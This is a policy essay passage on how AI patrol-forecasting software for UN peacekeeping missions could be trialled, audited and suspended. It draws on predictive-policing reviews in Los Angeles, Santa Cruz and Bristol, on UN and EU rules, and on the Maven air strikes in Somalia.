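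Blair and Weintraub argued that their trial of army patrols in Cali was justified partly because experts disagreed about whether the patrols would help. The programme had also begun before the study and would have continued without it. City and army officials had already chosen the neighbourhoods, and the researchers randomised only the blocks within them. A mission could honestly claim the same uncertainty about two ways of distributing its existing patrols, since nobody knows which saves more lives, but not about whether patrols are better than no patrols.

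Consent is a harder problem. Residents of Cali who merely saw the soldiers could not agree or refuse to take part. The researchers considered this acceptable because the government has the right to decide on policing, the data collection respected people's autonomy, and requiring everyone's consent would have made the study impossible. A peacekeeping mission does not govern the country and relies on the host government's consent, which means little to villagers whom that government's army attacks. Asking local representatives, including women and displaced people, would be a partial substitute, but the mission could not tell them which villages had lost the draw, because an armed group that obtained the list would know where to attack.

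A specific warning must also override the lottery. If an informant reports that a militia is gathering near a village that lost the draw, the patrol has to go. The mission should still analyse that village as part of its original group, because moving such villages would put the most threatened ones in the patrolled group. Overriding the lottery protects people but makes the trial slower. If warnings bring patrols to one comparison village in five for the whole trial, the number of attacks the trial must record rises from 640 to about 950, which is four years' worth.

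Finally, the mission needs a way to detect harm done by the patrols themselves. In Cali, civilian monitors rode with the soldiers and recorded one minor case of verbal abuse. The researchers could have ended the study if the monitors had seen more. But when interviewers spoke to residents in private, people on and near the patrolled blocks reported somewhat more abuse, mostly by the police, who, unlike the soldiers, could make arrests. The evidence for this increase is weak, but it suggests that a mission should ask residents in private about abuse, because monitors who travel with a patrol may not see what happens after it leaves.

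## Who checks such a system and who can stop it

These tests need someone who can obtain the records and someone with the power to act on the results. A mission that has invested in forecasting software may not want to look hard for its faults. In cities, campaigners, journalists and official watchdogs did much of the checking, often after the police had used the software for years.

### How outsiders checked police systems

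In May 2018, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, published a critical report on the Los Angeles police's predictive policing and asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The civilian board that oversees the police ordered one that August, which led to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

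Unlike most critics, the inspector general had access to logs of where police cars had been. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 of PredPol's boxes. About 74 per cent of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving through. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building.

The department also kept a second set of figures, based on codes that officers entered by hand, and the two sets differed widely. In one part of the city, officers' codes added up to 3,877 hours in the boxes over a year, while the location devices recorded 901. In another, the codes added up to 9 hours and the devices recorded 373. By the officers' codes, time in the boxes rose by 41 per cent citywide between 2017 and 2018 while vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent, but the inspector general declined to conclude from this that PredPol worked.

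An auditor needs statistical skill as well as access. The review did not test whether the forecasts were accurate or whether the crime records behind them were biased. It also repeated the claim from the Los Angeles trial that patrols using the model cut crime twice as much as patrols using analysts' maps, without mentioning that chance could explain the difference.

The inspector general could only recommend steps such as reconciling the two sets of logs, publishing regular figures and seeking independent evaluations. The department kept PredPol for another year. When it dropped the software in April 2020, the police chief cited the financial strain of the pandemic, although the department had been using PredPol for free at the time of the review.

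Santa Cruz, also in California, was among the first American cities to adopt predictive policing, and in June 2020 it became the first to ban it, by a unanimous council vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The ban covers forecasts about places. KQED reports that the police had already stopped using the software in 2017 under a new chief, so the vote did not show whether a council could take away a tool that officers relied on.

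According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), an American advocacy group, the Santa Cruz council can lift the ban only if it finds that the technology and its data meet the standards of peer-reviewed research and protect people's civil rights. The software's supporters therefore have to make the case for it, and critics do not need police logs to keep it out. In Los Angeles, the software stayed in use while critics tried to obtain evidence against it.

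Journalists had a harder time than the inspector general. The Markup could check the Plainfield forecasts only because millions of PredPol's forecasts had ended up on an unsecured server and the police there agreed to share their crime reports. By the time the results appeared in 2023, PredPol's successor company was preparing to close.

Amnesty International UK based its February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, largely on freedom-of-information requests. It found that almost three-quarters of British police forces used technology to try to predict crime, and argued that this breached the country's human rights obligations. Such requests can establish that a force uses a tool, but they seldom produce the daily forecasts that would show how well it works. Amnesty International UK's *19,403 people called on the UK to ban "crime predicting" technology* describes the public response, but the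 government did not impose a ban. In January 2026 it earmarked £4 million for an AI-driven map of crime hot spots in England and Wales, according to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, *The police won’t be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026).

### Britain's new centre for police AI

The British government set up a national centre called PoliceAI in 2026. Its staff will test products before police forces buy them and publish a register of the AI tools in use, with the purpose and known risks of each. But the chief officer of each force, not the centre, will judge whether using a tool is ethical and make operational decisions about what it produces, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

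The register may have large gaps. The government expects it to follow the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, which allow public bodies to withhold information to protect investigations, national security or commercial interests. Statewatch's *England and Wales* notes that completing the register does not appear to be compulsory, although the government says it "will act" if a chief constable does not complete it. Statewatch reports that researchers have mapped 70 uses of AI in criminal justice, and that no specific law governs police use of AI.

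A case from Bristol illustrates the weakness of leaving checks to the force itself. The city council and Avon and Somerset Police built models that scored people, including children, for various risks. Oversight could fail in the same way for models that make forecasts about places. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that the models drew on a database that began in 2016 and holds records on close to half a million people, few of whom knew of it for many years.

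The authorities eventually shut down two of the models as inaccurate and unfit for operational use, without telling the public. Cardoso (2026) adds in *Police use of AI* that the police said they had an ethics group to review such systems, but a 2023 records request showed that it had never met. The force said this was because no ethical issues had arisen with any model, though the group was presumably supposed to look for them.

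Avon and Somerset Police say they monitor their models regularly and turn them off when appropriate. The force did turn off the two models, so its internal check had some value, but this took years, and nobody outside could tell whether the scores had already done harm. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports concern that children at risk of exploitation may have "slipped through the net". If a mission quietly withdrew a faulty forecast, outsiders would likewise be unable to tell whether villages that had gone without patrols had been harmed as a result.

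### UN rules and oversight bodies

No UN rule deals specifically with software that allocates patrols, but several general ones would apply.

In 2022 the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. These apply to any AI that a UN organisation uses, from design to retirement, so they would cover a patrol forecast. They require organisations to avoid harm and discrimination, to be open about how a system works, and to have ways to assess its impact and audit it. People must be able to override the system, and as a rule may not leave life-and-death decisions to it.

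That last requirement is hard to apply to patrols. A ranked list of grid cells formally leaves the decision to the commander. But if the commander sends patrols to the top 40 cells every week without considering the others, the list in effect determines who gets protection. The principles do not specify how much independent thought a commander must give the decision, and they do not give any outside body the power to halt a system that breaches them.

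The UN's peacekeeping-intelligence policy, introduced in 2017 and revised in 2019, governs how missions gather and analyse information for decisions. It forbids clandestine methods, requires respect for human rights and makes the head of mission accountable for the work. A forecast based on SAGE records would fall under it. But the policy mainly concerns how staff collect, handle and share information, and it sets no accuracy standard for software. It also restricts sensitive information to people who need it for their work, which protects informants but can deny independent researchers access.

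Another policy requires the UN to assess the risk of grave abuses before it supports non-UN security forces, and it counts joint operations as support. If a forecast led to more joint operations with the host army, the mission would have to consider the army's conduct but would not have to examine the forecast.

The Office of Internal Oversight Services, which the General Assembly created in 1994, is the body best placed to audit a forecast. It audits, inspects and evaluates UN operations, can start work on its own initiative and has a right to see the records it needs. It has already evaluated the protection of civilians, reporting in 2014 that missions had responded immediately to only 101 of 507 incidents involving civilians between 2010 and 2013.

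The same office could compare stored forecasts with patrol routes and later attacks. But UN records omit incidents nobody reported, so the office would need money for a survey or satellite images, as well as staff who understand feedback loops. The office is also part of the UN, and it can recommend that a mission stop using software but can't compel the mission to stop.

The Security Council sets a mission's mandate and can compel it to stop using a forecasting system. The Council usually asks the Secretary-General to report on each large mission every few months. Those reports cover violence and the mission's response, but they don't have to explain how commanders chose patrol routes. The Council could also require an account of any forecasting system, including which districts lost patrols after the mission began using it. But diplomats renewing a mandate argue about troop numbers and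 relations with the host government, and they are unlikely to notice a flaw in a ranking of grid cells unless an auditor points it out.

People who lost relatives in a village without patrols would have almost no legal remedy. The UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts, and Dutch courts upheld that immunity when relatives of the men murdered at Srebrenica in 1995 tried to sue it. The relatives had limited success against the Netherlands, which had supplied the peacekeepers. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court found the state liable for 10 per cent of the damages over some 350 men who had been in the peacekeepers' care until the troops made them leave the compound. A claim over a missing patrol would be much harder to prove, because relatives would have to show that a patrol would have gone to the village if the software had ranked it higher, and that the patrol would have saved somebody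 there.

### The limits of the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence. The ban generally does not cover forecasts that a street will have burglaries or that a district will be attacked, because they do not assess a person.

The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It is less clear whether peacekeeping counts as military. The preamble says that a military system comes under the act if it is used for civilian or humanitarian purposes, and a mission that sends soldiers to protect villagers does not clearly belong to either category.

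The act probably would not cover a mission in the DRC, because it applies to systems that are sold or used in the EU or whose output is used there, and the mission would use its forecasts in the DRC. If a European company also sold the software to police forces in Europe, it would have to follow any rules that applied to that version, and the mission might benefit indirectly. But a mission cannot assume that a product legal in Europe is safe for allocating patrols.

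### Checking by outcomes

When a military keeps its records secret, outsiders can still examine what happened to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) does this for American air strikes in Somalia. The study, published in November by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, is about the choice of attack targets, not patrols. In December 2017 the American military introduced AI at an air base in Somalia. The AI came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software detects people and vehicles in drone footage. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the American military began using AI in targeting, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it.

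These are two separate findings, and the second is easier to defend. The American military still keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. They can only compare the periods before and after Maven was introduced, and other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent.

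Suppose strikes rise from 30 to 60 a year and civilian deaths from 15 to 36. Total deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have risen only from 0.5 to 0.6. Looser rules could explain even the rise per strike, because they let the military attack targets with more civilians nearby, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the extra deaths. But if its supporters say it makes strikes much safer, they have to explain why no improvement is visible.

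Shabibi also describes how long it can take the public to learn that AI played a part in a death. In 2019 an American helicopter attacked a vehicle in Barisha, Syria, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. Maven's software had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The military had rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

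The outcomes of patrol decisions would be harder to interpret than those of air strikes, where investigators can ask who fired and who died. When a militia attacks a village without a patrol, the software contributed only by sending soldiers elsewhere, and even a good system would leave many villages without patrols. Outsiders could still compare attacks before and after a mission began using forecasts, and they would learn more if the mission introduced forecasts in some districts earlier than in others. They would need to know when each district began using them, and the mission could publish those dates some months later without revealing much.

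### Openness and security

If the mission published its current forecasts, armed groups could see where it expects to send patrols and attack somewhere else. A published forecast can also endanger informants. If a village's rating jumps the day after a resident calls the mission, people in the village may guess who made the call. But if the forecasts are kept secret, villagers and researchers cannot use them to find out that the mission has overlooked a district.

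From the start, a mission can safely publish what data the software uses, which kinds of attack it counts and how it has performed in tests. As in the two-village game, the mission can also reveal how it splits its patrols, but not each day's choice. The host government would read anything the mission published, so the mission has to keep confidential the details of how it gathers reports of attacks by the army.

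One proposal is to release forecasts after a delay, but a short delay may not be enough. In the Los Angeles trial, 62 per cent of the boxes the model picked appeared again 30 days later, so a month-old map would have been a fairly good guide to the current one. If a tenth of the original cells still on a mission's list drop off each month and never return, 28 per cent remain after a year and 8 per cent after two. The mission should measure how quickly its rankings change before choosing a delay. It could publish totals for whole provinces sooner.

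A two-year delay is too long when an error is causing deaths now. The mission therefore also needs auditors with security clearance who can see current forecasts, patrol routes and raw reports, and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. If the mission chose and paid these auditors, they might become as ineffective as Bristol's ethics group. It would be better for the Office of Internal Oversight Services or a panel at UN headquarters to appoint them, and to include at least one statistician and one person who knows the communities concerned. The auditors should also be free to say publicly when the mission refuses them a record.

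The auditors would need a log of when commanders followed the software's advice and when they overrode it. Each week the system would store the software's list, the commander's list, a short reason for each difference and what happened afterwards. The mission in Mali already kept a similar record with its form for tracking warnings. Location devices should record the patrol routes, since the hand-entered figures in Los Angeles were unreliable.

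Such a log can make the software's choices look better than the commander's, because patrols prevent some attacks in the cells the commander added. Suppose that attacks occur in 12 per cent of the cells that the commander removed from the list and in 8 per cent of those the commander added. If patrols prevent 30 per cent of attacks, about 11 per cent of the added cells would have had attacks without them, so the cells the commander chose were nearly as dangerous as the ones the software chose.

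If commanders have to justify in a log every departure from the software's list, but never have to justify following it, they will soon learn that following it is safer for their careers. If a massacre then occurs in a village that the software ranked low, they can blame the software. Commanders should therefore also have to give reasons for a random sample of the decisions where they agreed with the software.

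### A rule for suspending the system

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend an AI targeting system's use in similar missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approval process. The public would then get an explanation of the system's role. The article compares this to software teams that stop releasing new features once a service exceeds an agreed amount of failure. It also cites the Red Cross, which recommends re-testing or suspending military AI when its reliability, safety or legality is in doubt.

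The main advantage of such a rule is that officials commit to it before they have a failure to explain away. But a rule for air strikes cannot be applied unchanged to patrols. Suppose a mission's map has 900 low-rated cells, each with a forecast 1 per cent chance of an attack in any month. If the forecast is right, there will still be attacks in about nine of them each month. A rule that suspended the software after any attack in a low-rated cell would therefore suspend an accurate system almost every month.

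The mission could instead act when low-rated cells have many more attacks than the forecast implies. If nine are expected each month, chance alone would produce 16 or more in about 2 per cent of months, or roughly once in four years. If the true rate had doubled to 18 a month, attacks would reach a threshold of 16 in about 71 per cent of months. These figures assume that attacks are independent, and clustered attacks would cause more false alarms. They also assume that the mission learns of the attacks, which is least likely in neglected districts. A second trigger should therefore use outside evidence, such as a survey or satellite images of burned villages, alongside the monthly warning signs.

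A single massacre should prompt a review within days, even if the whole system keeps running. The reviewers would ask whether the village had sent warnings, how the software had handled them and whether similar villages were in the same position.

A military that suspends a targeting tool can postpone its strikes, but a mission that suspends its forecasts still has to send out patrols the next morning. Its analysts will have to choose where the patrols go, and they will do it badly if they have not drawn up their own list for two years. The mission should therefore have them produce one every week, which would also give auditors a list to compare with the software's.

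Someone other than the software's sponsors has to decide when to restart it. The head of mission could have the power to suspend the system at once, and a panel outside the mission could decide whether the fault had been found and fixed. As in Santa Cruz, the people who want to use the system should have to produce the evidence.

### The case for a ban and the case against

Supporters of a ban can point out that official checks in cities came late and changed little. Los Angeles used PredPol for almost nine years, and Bristol also used its models for years. Outside checks would probably be weaker in a war zone, where villagers cannot vote out the head of mission, sue the UN or file a freedom-of-information request. If nobody can detect that a district has lost its protection, it is reasonable to ban a system that might cause that loss. A ban is also simple to enforce, while an audit needs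 years of money and attention, both of which the organisation is short of.

The alternative is to allow the software only under audit. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil liberties group Liberty, calls for independent testing before use, continuous monitoring, a traceable record of every decision and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. It summarises one demand as "If you can't audit it, you can't use it." Under these terms, a mission could not use the software until it had auditors, stored forecasts and a working rule for suspending the system. The mission might, however, meet these conditions only on paper.

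A third argument is that commanders' unaided judgement has the same faults and leaves fewer records. There is good evidence for the claim about faults. Ordinary hot-spot policing also drifted in the Baltimore simulation, and missions without an algorithm already respond more weakly to killings by state forces. In Los Angeles, police used PredPol alongside zones that officers picked and local commanders approved, and the inspector general had to recommend written rules for choosing these zones. Up to about a third of the recorded police time in them came from cars parked at police buildings. The trend in violent crime was better inside the zones than outside in seven of 13 areas, and the same or worse in the other six. In three of those six, violent crime rose inside the zones while it fell outside.

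Software can store every ranking it produces, while commanders may never share their reasons. But stored records help only if outsiders can see them, and 37 departments would not provide theirs to The Markup. Several missions could also adopt the same product and neglect the same kinds of village, whereas different commanders make different mistakes. Most commanders leave after a year or so, and a successor may visit a valley that the previous one ignored. Software trained on the old records will probably keep ranking that valley low.

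The lack of records is therefore a better reason to start keeping them than to buy software. A mission could start now by having commanders write down each week which places they considered, where they sent patrols and why. Auditors could check those choices for the same gaps and feedback, and if the mission later introduced a forecast, it could compare the forecast with the commanders' recorded choices.
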